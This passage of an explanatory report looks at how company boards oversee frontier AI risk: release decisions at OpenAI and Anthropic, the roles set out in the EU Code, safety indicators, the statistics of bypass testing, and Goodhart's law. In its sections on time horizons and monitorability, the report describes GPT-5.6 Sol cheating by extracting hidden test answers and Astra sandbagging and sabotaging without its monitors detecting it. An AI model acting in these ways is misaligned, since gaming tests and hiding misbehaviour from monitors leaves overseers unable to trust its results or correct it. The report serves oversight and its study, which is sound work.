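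OpenAI's 2025 framework contained no safeguards standard for models classified as Critical. It required the company to halt further development until it had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The coalition Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical without having made that update. OpenAI had also restarted its largest training run on August 28. The coalition argues that OpenAI was improvising its precautions, which included isolated test environments and additional monitoring.

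The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept many projects related to Astra or cybersecurity on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The new requirements may well have been stricter than anything it would have written in 2025. But when executives write a standard for a model that is already waiting for approval, the safety team has no settled limit to report against. A board committee with an approval right can then ask for the standard before it considers the model, and can refuse to approve both at once.

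Decisions other than release also matter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's precautions among research, internal use and public release. The agreement with California extends the committee's oversight to model development, but the only example it gives of the committee's strongest power is halting a release. A veto over public release could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because the company was still testing them.

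### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but it has no nonprofit parent. Its Responsible Scaling Policy gives a central role to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who must ensure that the company designs the policy well and follows it.

Under the October 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to proceed. They shared their decision and the evidence with the board and an outside trust before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. The officer also oversaw whether the work had enough resources, received reports that staff were breaking the policy, and told the board about serious cases. The February 2026 rewrite began requiring board approval when competitors are a major factor in a decision.

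A Reuters report, carried by KSL, on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public names Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell as members of the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which has to prove to regulators that its products are safe. Liddell is a former White House official. Neither man made his career in AI research, so they probably depend more than Kolter and Christiano do on someone else to explain the tests. The report doesn't mention any power of the committee to stop a release, but Anthropic's full board could stop one because it can overrule the chief executive.

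Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It has no vote on other shareholder matters or on individual models. If the trustees thought the board was too willing to accept risk, they could replace directors, but this would take time and would probably come after the decision that worried them.

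The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The company's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors, but this doesn't let them outvote the trust on the seats it fills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

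The founders' influence extends to the board's committees. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent committee for nominations and governance. According to KSL, the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or his delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) |
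| Directors who specialise in safety | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The board's safety and risk committee |
| What directors weigh on safety | Only the mission | The mission, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit's board | The trust chooses a majority; the founders have 50.1% of the vote on the others |

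The chief executive of either company could reject the safety team's advice. At OpenAI, a committee with a written right of approval could then intervene. At Anthropic, the team would need to persuade a board that has to balance safety against investors' interests, although trustees with no such interests will choose most of its directors.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The safety frameworks that three other developers published in February 2025 contain much less about directors. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sends plans for handling dangerous models to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* lets a leadership team decide whether to approve a model or require more work. In a draft framework, xAI said it intended to name an owner for each major risk.

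None of these documents gives a committee of directors the power to stop a release or describes what directors would learn about a disagreement between safety staff and executives. The boards may have such arrangements in private. Google is part of Alphabet, whose directors oversee many other businesses, so it would be useful to know which directors, if any, follow the tests of Google's AI models.

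### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about who should do what. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for the gravest risks at every level of the company, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy attitude to risk among staff. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

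The Code divides responsibility into four roles and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- *Ownership* belongs to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research and product. They pass parts of it down to the managers below them.
- *Support and monitoring* belongs to at least one executive who does not also run research or product development.
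- *Assurance*, an evidence-backed judgement that the system works, belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

This is close to the three lines model, with the board above the lines. A company may organise itself differently, but it then loses the presumption that it fulfils the commitment and has to show that its own arrangement does so. The Code also expects the company's governing body to oversee how the company allocates resources, including people, money, information and computing power. A board therefore can't simply assign a duty and leave the safety team to compete with product teams for computing power.

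OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code and gives the subsidiary's board oversight "for EU purposes". Material changes to the framework go to the Irish directors and the nonprofit's safety committee. The section on responsibilities does not name the executive who monitors risk independently of research, or say how many staff or computers the people responsible have. It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail. The public document is a summary, so the full version may be more precise.

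It is also unclear how much the Irish directors could do. They could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but the people who build and test it mostly answer to executives in California. If those executives reject the safety team's advice, the nonprofit's committee is better placed to intervene.

The coalition calls this framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, under this framework OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outside testers when it thinks a model needs deeper testing and they are available. The coalition worries that OpenAI will treat the weaker document as the binding one because California can penalise breaches of it. OpenAI (2026) addressed this kind of concern when it published the document on May 28, describing the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how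 it manages the most serious risks.

### When one team builds the safeguards and judges them

In the three lines model, engineers who build a filter to block dangerous requests are in the first line, and colleagues who try to defeat the filter and advise against releasing it are in the second.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and makes recommendations, which is second-line work. But OpenAI describes its members as internal safety leaders, and any who lead teams that build safeguards might have to judge their own teams' work. Under OpenAI's framework, staff also choose each safeguard, how to measure it and what score counts as success. The company could give these tasks to different people, but that procedure doesn't require it.

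Suppose a team has to keep the share of attempts that get past its filter below 1%, as in the earlier worked example. It collects all the tricks it knows, trains the filter on them, and tests the filter with 1,000 new attempts based on the same tricks. Six succeed, so the team reports 0.6%. A separate group spends two months inventing tricks the team hadn't thought of, and 50 of its 1,000 attempts succeed. At that 5% success rate, the yearly risk from biological misuse would be 0.2%, which is five times what the board allowed for that danger and twice what it allowed for all dangers combined.

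Even if the team that built the filter was completely honest, it tested the filter only against attacks it could imagine, and it had already used those ideas to build it. The board would not hear from anyone who imagined different attacks. It would also miss useful disagreements, because a team that both builds and judges a filter will settle most of them before any report reaches the directors.

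Separating testers from builders has drawbacks. The builders know best where their filter is weak, and few people can do this work. Outsiders may waste weeks on attacks that the builders could have ruled out in an hour. It makes sense for builders to test their own work first and share everything they know about its flaws. Someone else should then choose the final test and report the result, along with any objections from the builders.

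### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly put research and safety under one executive in July 2026, when its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Saachi Jain took over as interim head and that the safety department would report to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded to vice president of research and safety. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described one executive in charge of the research and safety teams.

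The company's chief research officer said the change would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. This matters because a safety team that first sees a finished model can do little except object, and by then the company may have promised it to customers. An executive who runs research can also halt it. In August, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said researchers could not proceed with their workloads until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. A head of safety without authority over research might only have been able to ask for this.

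However, the same executive is now responsible for research that each stoppage delays. Under the Code's model arrangement, she fits the role of risk owner, and the company still needs another executive to monitor her decisions. OpenAI may have one, since its compliance and security chiefs both help update its governance framework. The nonprofit's committee should find out who it is and whether that person can bring a disagreement to it directly. In October 2024, Anthropic similarly combined a senior research post with the job of enforcing its safety policy by appointing Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer.

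A second dispute followed in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, the company divided this work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

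An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that both sides agreed that the work was divided by subject.

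This division matters more to a board than whether the team still exists, because dangers in one field can affect another. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get past OpenAI's monitoring, which could leave the company unable to track all its other risks. A cybersecurity specialist may not know which biological tests depend on that monitoring, and a biologist may not know that it is vulnerable. If Jain is responsible for combining their findings, the directors should expect one assessment from her that covers these interactions, as well as a report from each specialist.

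### Whether a mandate is precise enough to assess

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined the preparedness team's mandate mostly as a list of activities. The team had to carry out research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group with recommendations. A director could check whether the reports arrived, but the team could deliver them all and still miss a dangerous capability.

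The 2025 version comes closer to describing a result. It calls for tests that rarely raise false alarms (high precision) and rarely miss a model that has crossed a threshold (high recall). It doesn't give a number for either, and one would be hard to calculate because few models have crossed a threshold so far. A board could still ask for a more limited measure, such as the number of times outside testers found a dangerous ability that the company's own tests had missed.

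A promise of resources can be vague even when it includes a number. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. If that was 20 computers out of 100, and the company had 1,000 three years later, it could keep its promise while giving the team 2% of its computing power. The announcement didn't say how much the team would get each year, so nobody could tell after ten months whether OpenAI was behind.

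Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received the computing power it was promised and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, had resigned. He wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

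A board that judged this team only by its research would have partly blamed it for a shortage of computing power that others caused. The directors needed a simple record of how much the team asked for, how much it received, who refused the rest and which work it dropped as a result. That record should not come only from the team, which has an interest in blaming a shortage. The staff who allocate the company's computers would have most of the figures.

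By August 2026, OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20% additional computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This suggests that the company takes monitoring seriously, but directors also have to ask what the monitors cover. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it later acknowledged that they had not been running on the evaluations involved.

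## Risk and control indicators, and what they can measure

Most of the numbers that directors see are either key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, or control indicators, such as a filter's failure rate. Any number a safety team reports has gaps in what it covers. For example, OpenAI's directors could have received an accurate count of everything the company's monitors caught and still learned nothing about the evaluations that the monitors didn't cover.

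### What makes an indicator usable

A monthly report on "brake condition" would be of little use to the delivery firm's directors, because two honest inspectors might judge the same van differently. They could use a count of the vans that have gone more than 10,000 miles since their last brake inspection, which a clerk takes from the odometers every Monday. If each depot manager gets a warning when a van reaches 9,000 miles since its last inspection and has to take it off the road at 10,000, the response is decided in advance and doesn't require a meeting.

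An AI developer's indicators need the same details. For the 1% limit on bypasses in the earlier worked example, the company might write down:

- Definition: the share of attempts in which a tester, working for up to five days, gets usable help with a biological weapon.
- Data source: tests by a group that did not build the safeguards.
- Owner: the executive in charge of the safeguards.
- Warning level: 0.5%.
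- Limit: 1%.
- Action: at 0.5%, the owner has two weeks to propose improvements. Above 1%, the company blocks advanced biology questions until the safeguards pass a new test.

Campos and colleagues recommend keeping such entries in a risk register that every employee can consult. The register would also list the size of each risk before and after safeguards, and a plan for reducing it, with deadlines and resources.

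Vague definitions make even accurate figures hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work during one week in July, or about 12% counting only research that AI was driving. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same 6% to 12% as going to safety monitoring. Safety work could include research on training better-behaved models, so a company might run very few monitors and still report 12%. A director checking whether a safety team got its promised resources would need to know which description is correct and whether that week was typical.

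The warning level depends on how fast the risk grows, how often the team tests for it, and how long the response takes. Suppose a developer must have stronger security in place once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking ability. Scores rise by five points a month, the team runs the test every two months, and the security work takes four months. A model just below the warning level at one test could be ten points above it at the next, and would gain another twenty while the engineers worked. The warning level therefore has to be 30%. A warning at 55% would give the engineers at most one of the four months they need.

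Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount. They also want tests at regular intervals, because better prompts and tools can make a finished model more capable without further training.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A *lagging indicator*, such as the number of collisions last year, measures harm that has already happened. A *leading indicator* changes before the amount of harm does. For example, the number of overdue brake inspections can be expected to change before the number of collisions does.

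Lagging indicators are easier to trust because they count events that everyone agrees are harmful, such as collisions. They are almost useless for the worst AI dangers, since the count of catastrophes stays at zero until one happens. Boards therefore have to rely mostly on leading indicators, whose assumed connection with harm may be wrong. For example, a model's high score on a biology test matters only if the questions resemble the steps that are hard enough to stop people from making weapons.

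Near misses are a useful compromise. Mint reports that Anthropic passed every action of its AI agents through an automatic monitor, which analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That is roughly 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, which is plenty to study. But if the rate fell by half, directors couldn't tell whether the agents were behaving better or the monitor was missing more bad actions. Staff could find out by inserting known bad actions among the agents' actions and counting how many the monitor blocks.

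A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. If 50 is the number staff have time to read, it will stay at 50 however dangerous the agents become. A board would learn more from how many of those 50 turned out to be serious, and from a random sample of the transcripts nobody read.

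Some leading indicators come from outside the company. For example, Campos and colleagues suggest watching for increased use of language models in cybercrime. This would help with the weakest part of the earlier bypass calculation, the guess about how many people are attempting a bypass.

### Pairing a danger with its safeguard

Capability scores and safeguard scores are of little use without each other. A filter that fails 5% of the time may be adequate for a model that provides no more biology than a textbook, but far too weak for one that can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure.

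Campos and colleagues pair capability thresholds with safeguard thresholds. When a capability reading is above its threshold, the safeguard reading must be above its own. Below the capability threshold the rule requires nothing, but a sensible board would still ask about the safeguard reading, because the company may need months to improve it.

One suggestion for choosing the capability threshold is to ask experts which tasks would change the real-world risk if a model could do them. For example, a panel might estimate which hacking task a model would have to master to increase a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Tests built from such tasks would give directors a score they could relate to real-world risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks developers to translate their risk tolerance into both risk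 indicators and control indicators.

Campos and colleagues divide control indicators, which measure safeguards, into three groups. *Containment* indicators cover who could steal or access the model, and the authors want outsiders to audit them. *Deployment* indicators cover misuse and accidents, such as how many times a month users get past the safeguards. *Assurance process* indicators are for models so capable that the company needs positive evidence of safety, not just a failure to find problems. One example is the percentage of a model's internal components that researchers can explain accurately. As of early 2025, the authors knew of no method that could provide strong evidence of this kind for language models.

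The table gives some candidates for a board to consider.

| Danger | Risk indicator | Control indicator | How the pair could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Score on tasks that experts chose because they hold attackers back | Share of full attempts by independent testers that get past the safeguards | Real attackers may try methods that the testers did not |
| Loss of control | Length of task a model can complete without help | Share of deliberately planted sabotage that monitors catch | Planted sabotage may be easier to spot than the real thing |
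| Security | Number of people and systems with access to the model's files | Share of simulated thefts that staff stop in time | Staff may know that an exercise is under way |

When a risk indicator is paired with a control indicator, underestimating the capability is worse than underestimating the safeguard. A team that underestimates the safeguard makes the company spend too much improving it, but if the team underestimates the capability, the rule never applies and nobody has to show that the safeguard works. Campos and colleagues therefore want capability tests to produce an upper estimate, with testers working at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a real attacker would.

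They also concede that current methods make it hard to connect test scores to amounts of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the pace of technological change. The thresholds in any pair will be rough for some time, and a board should expect its safety team to revise them.

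### How many clean tests a limit needs

Even if testers make 100 attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds, its true failure rate could still be well above zero, and simple algebra shows how far above.

If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail to get through is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

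(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

After 100 clean attempts the bound is 3%, so the team cannot yet claim to be within a 1% limit. It would need about 300 clean attempts to claim that, and about 3,000 for a 0.1% limit. In the earlier example, the acceptable bypass rate fell to 0.01% if both of the company's estimates were ten times too low. A team would need 30,000 clean attempts to support a limit that strict.

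These numbers are large because each attempt in the example stands for one person's whole effort. 300 attempts at five working days each would keep one tester busy for more than six years, and 3,000 would take more than sixty. Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts cheaply, but a company then has to show that these attackers are as inventive as a determined person.

Each bypass raises the number of attempts the team needs. With one bypass, it needs about 470 attempts to show that it is within the 1% limit. The team in the previous section that saw six bypasses in 1,000 attempts and reported 0.6% had an upper bound of about 1.2%. Even if its attempts had been perfectly realistic, it hadn't shown that it was within the limit. To show that, it needed to see no more than four bypasses. An indicator's definition should therefore specify whether the limit applies to the observed share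 or to the upper bound.

Applying the limit to the upper bound is safer, but it often rejects good safeguards. A safeguard that fails only 0.5% of the time, twice as good as the limit requires, has just a 22% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. A team under pressure may be tempted to fix something small and run the test again. If the true failure rate is 1% and the fixes achieve nothing, ten rounds of 300 attempts give about a 40% chance that at least one round has no failures. A board that sees only that round would be badly misled, so it should ask how many rounds were run.

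### Why attackers who adapt break the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that each attempt has the same chance of producing a failure, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Testers often break this assumption without meaning to. If 300 attempts are variations on ten tricks, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts, and ten attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

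A test in which 300 attempts all fail to bypass a model's safeguards suggests a bypass rate under 1%, provided that real attacks resemble the tested ones. Real attackers deliberately change their methods. Someone whose request is refused can reword it, split it into harmless-looking pieces or pretend to be a vaccine researcher, learning from each refusal. Finding a method that works may take hundreds of failures, but that method may then work nearly every time, and whoever finds it can post it online. The bypass rate among people who know the method could jump from under 1% to almost 100% overnight, with no change to the model or its safeguards. The test results would still be accurate for the 300 attacks tried, but these attackers would no longer be using those attacks.

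It makes more sense to measure how much effort an attacker needs. A company could give skilled testers a month, let them share what they learn, and record how long they take to find the first reliable bypass. If eight experts find none in four weeks, the board can ask whether the people it worries about could put in more effort than that, though the result doesn't convert neatly into a yearly probability. After release, the company could also track how many hours engineers take to close a new bypass after its first use.

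According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), before the company released its Astra model, staff checked that it resisted bypasses from earlier rounds of testing, then ran new rounds with the company's latest automated attackers. Repeating old attacks shows whether engineers have reintroduced a weakness they had fixed. Only the new rounds provide evidence about what an inventive attacker might find next. A report that combined the two into one success rate would therefore look better with every old attack added.

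### A time horizon with three values

The 50% time horizon, estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this differs from how long the model can keep running. A board worried about losing control of AI might well choose the time horizon as a risk indicator, because a model that can finish long tasks without help can also do more damage on its own.

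In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
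|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a board had required extra safeguards at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the limit by METR's standard method and above it by the other two. None of the three ways of treating cheating is obviously right. A customer who wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure. For someone concerned about danger, the ability to find the hidden answers is itself worrying, although it doesn't show that the model could have done the task honestly.

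METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. The judgement seems reasonable, but once the independent measurement failed, the evaluators had to rely partly on the developer's own numbers.

A board can learn from how METR published the result. METR reported all three figures and explained the scoring, so readers could see how fragile the standard figure was. The cheating rate is also worth using as an indicator. METR warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect this rate, so a fair comparison between models would need to keep the wording the same.

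### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another AI system can check this text, called the *chain of thought*, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. *Monitorability* is how well they can detect misbehaviour this way.

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's longer technical document, which calls the decrease "substantial".

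OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own work.

Flags can drop because a model misbehaves less or because the monitors catch less of its misbehavior. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 80% of it, producing 80 flags, while a newer model produces 40 flags. If the monitors still catch 80%, the newer model misbehaved 50 times. If they now catch only 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as the older model. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's flags may depend less on the model's written reasoning than this example assumes, so a director would need to ask how much they do.

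Most of the evidence that Astra is harder to monitor comes from tests in which staff instructed the model to hide, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely to break safety rules. A board should still treat the monitors' detection rate as a control indicator with its own limit. When the rate falls, the directors need a list of every other indicator that relies on those monitors.

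### An index that Anthropic compiled itself

Anthropic's September report also included an index of how much of its AI research its model, Claude, performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

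A board could use this as a leading indicator for loss of control, since people may find it harder to understand systems that AI increasingly builds. But Mint reports that Anthropic built the measurement itself by examining internal messages and other documents. These may leave out work that people did in conversation and never wrote down, which would make Claude's share look larger than it was. The measurement also depends on judging whether Claude led a piece of work or only collaborated on it. If those judgements became more generous between February and August, they would explain part of the increase.

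Checking this would take fairly little effort. People outside the research teams could rate a few hundred randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing the original ratings, and repeat the exercise each time. They could also re-rate some of the older work to find out whether their own standards had shifted.

Boards cannot easily substitute staff surveys for other indicators. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic that relied partly on a survey of employees about their use of its models. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

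OpenAI has a similar difficulty. It announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of this kind of automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Directors can demand more than the public can, but they will see much the same self-assessment unless they ask for a separate measurement.

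### How Silicon Valley Bank changed its measurement

None of these companies has been shown to have changed a measurement to meet a limit. A bank did change one, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined the case after the bank collapsed.

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It invested much of the money in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its customers could withdraw their deposits at any time, and most deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full.

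*Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, explains two indicators that banks commonly use to track interest-rate risk. *Net interest income* is what a bank earns on its loans and investments minus what it pays on deposits and borrowing. It shows the near-term effect of a change in rates. *Economic value of equity* is roughly what the bank's existing assets are worth minus its debts, counting all future payments on both. It shows the longer-term effect, so it can reveal trouble that hasn't yet affected earnings.

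According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, Silicon Valley Bank had been breaching its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with a breach by changing an assumption about the "duration" of deposits, in effect how long customers would leave their money in the bank.

An example, again with invented figures, shows why that helps. A bank owns $100 of bonds, owes $90 to depositors and has $10 of equity. If rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose $6 in value. The bank also gains, because its cheap deposits save it from borrowing at the higher rate, and it gains more the longer the deposits stay.

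| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Fall in the value of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $6.00 | $1.80 | $4.20, or 42% |
| 5 years | $6.00 | $4.50 | $1.50, or 15% |

With a limit of 30%, the bank is in breach on the first line and well within its limit on the second, even though it has sold no bonds and gained no loyal customers.

Nobody knows exactly how long depositors will stay, so changing the assumption wasn't wrong in itself. The Federal Reserve called the new assumption "counterintuitive", presumably because rising rates give customers a reason to move their money. Over the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Later in 2022, when the bank began to fail its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, its managers switched to less conservative assumptions in those tests too.

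In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank failed the next morning. Its interest-rate indicator had shown the mismatch between long-term investments and short-term deposits for years, and supervisors knew about it. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions a report from the end of 2021 that recorded a breach. Supervisors still rated the bank's handling of interest-rate risk as satisfactory. The Federal Reserve has an interest in blaming the bank's managers, but its review also bluntly criticizes its own staff.

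Bloomberg Law later reported that the bank had published its economic value of equity for a decade but left it out of its last annual report, released two weeks before the collapse. The annual report did not explain the omission.

The Federal Reserve found that the indicators in the board's risk appetite also offered limited visibility into the bank's weaknesses, and that managers did not properly highlight the shortage of ready cash until November 2022. A standard industry indicator, "core" deposits as a share of assets, made the bank's funding look stable, although much of the money was in large accounts whose owners could all withdraw it at once.

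### Goodhart's law and its remedies

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. *Goodhart's law*, as people usually put it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a bank's staff have no particular reason to choose a flattering assumption about deposits until there is a limit on economic value.

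A safety indicator can become misleading without anyone being dishonest. Engineers who train a filter on the same tricks later used to test it are improving the number they were asked to improve. The model being measured can also adapt. If a company trained a model to stop writing suspicious reasoning, the model might stop scheming or might scheme without writing it down, and the monitors would give the same clean result in either case.

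The most helpful remedy at Silicon Valley Bank would have been a fixed definition for each indicator. Staff write down how they calculate the indicator, and anyone who wants to change the method needs approval from someone who is not bound by the limit. After a change, staff report the old and new versions together for about a year. Directors who saw 42% next to 15% would have asked what had changed. Managers may have a good reason for a new method, but they would have to explain it while directors could still see the old figure.

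The definitions of indicators eventually have to change, particularly in AI. METR's collection of tasks could no longer reliably measure the longest time horizons, and a company that kept using such a test would report a precise number with little meaning. Reporting results from both the old and new tests for a while lets a team make the change without hiding a bad result.

Independent measurement reduces the temptation to skew the number, because the people who produce it don't have to meet the limit. A company can also withhold a set of test attacks from the builders. Each result gives the builders hints about what the set contains, so it becomes less useful over time unless someone keeps adding new attacks.

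External evaluators also vary in how independent they are of the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to concern confidential information and made no changes to its conclusions as a result of it. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

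Whether to tie managers' pay to risk indicators is a harder question. The Federal Reserve criticised Silicon Valley Bank for tying senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, without any risk measures. Adding risk measures would give managers a reason to care about risk, but their pay would then also depend on the assumptions behind each measure. A board that wants to tie pay to risk should probably choose indicators that the managers don't measure themselves.

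Some indicators work best when developers don't train models against them. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against their written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions. OpenAI gives up an easy way to make its monitoring results look better, but bad results remain informative.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, because it suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If later models show far fewer such signs, METR says it could become more concerned, since they may have learned to evade detection. It thinks that outsiders cannot determine whether this has happened by testing a model before release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

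## Scorecards and reports to the board

Directors almost always see a summary of a test result rather than the result itself. Someone senior to the people who ran the test usually writes the summary, and everyone who shortens the result has to decide what to leave out.

### From a test result to a board paper

In the earlier example, a team made 1,000 attempts to get past its own filter, and six succeeded. The testers might write a forty-page report that gives the upper bound of about 1.2% and explains that most of the attacks were variations on tricks they already knew. Their manager cuts this to a paragraph, which gives a bypass rate of 0.6% against a limit of 1%, "with some uncertainty". An executive who has to fit twenty such paragraphs onto one page of the board paper writes "biological safeguards: within limit", which is shown as a green square on the slide for the meeting.

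Although nobody in this chain meant to mislead anyone, the testers never showed that the filter was within its limit, and a director cannot tell that from the green square.

Lawyers may soften the wording of a board paper in case it turns up in a lawsuit. The chief executive usually helps the chair decide how much time each subject gets at the meeting. Directors need summaries, but they can ask the company to keep every draft and record who made each change. The head of safety should see the final paper before the meeting and be free to attach a correction that nobody else may edit.

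Reports can also arrive too late. Suppose a board meets every 13 weeks and staff stop collecting figures six weeks before each meeting. The directors will not hear about a problem that appears the day after collection stops until 19 weeks later. OpenAI restarted its largest training run less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so a board on that schedule could have learned of the attack only after the restart. Regular reports are useful for following trends, but staff need a faster way to tell the board about urgent problems.

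### What a useful report contains

For the filter, a useful page might look like this:

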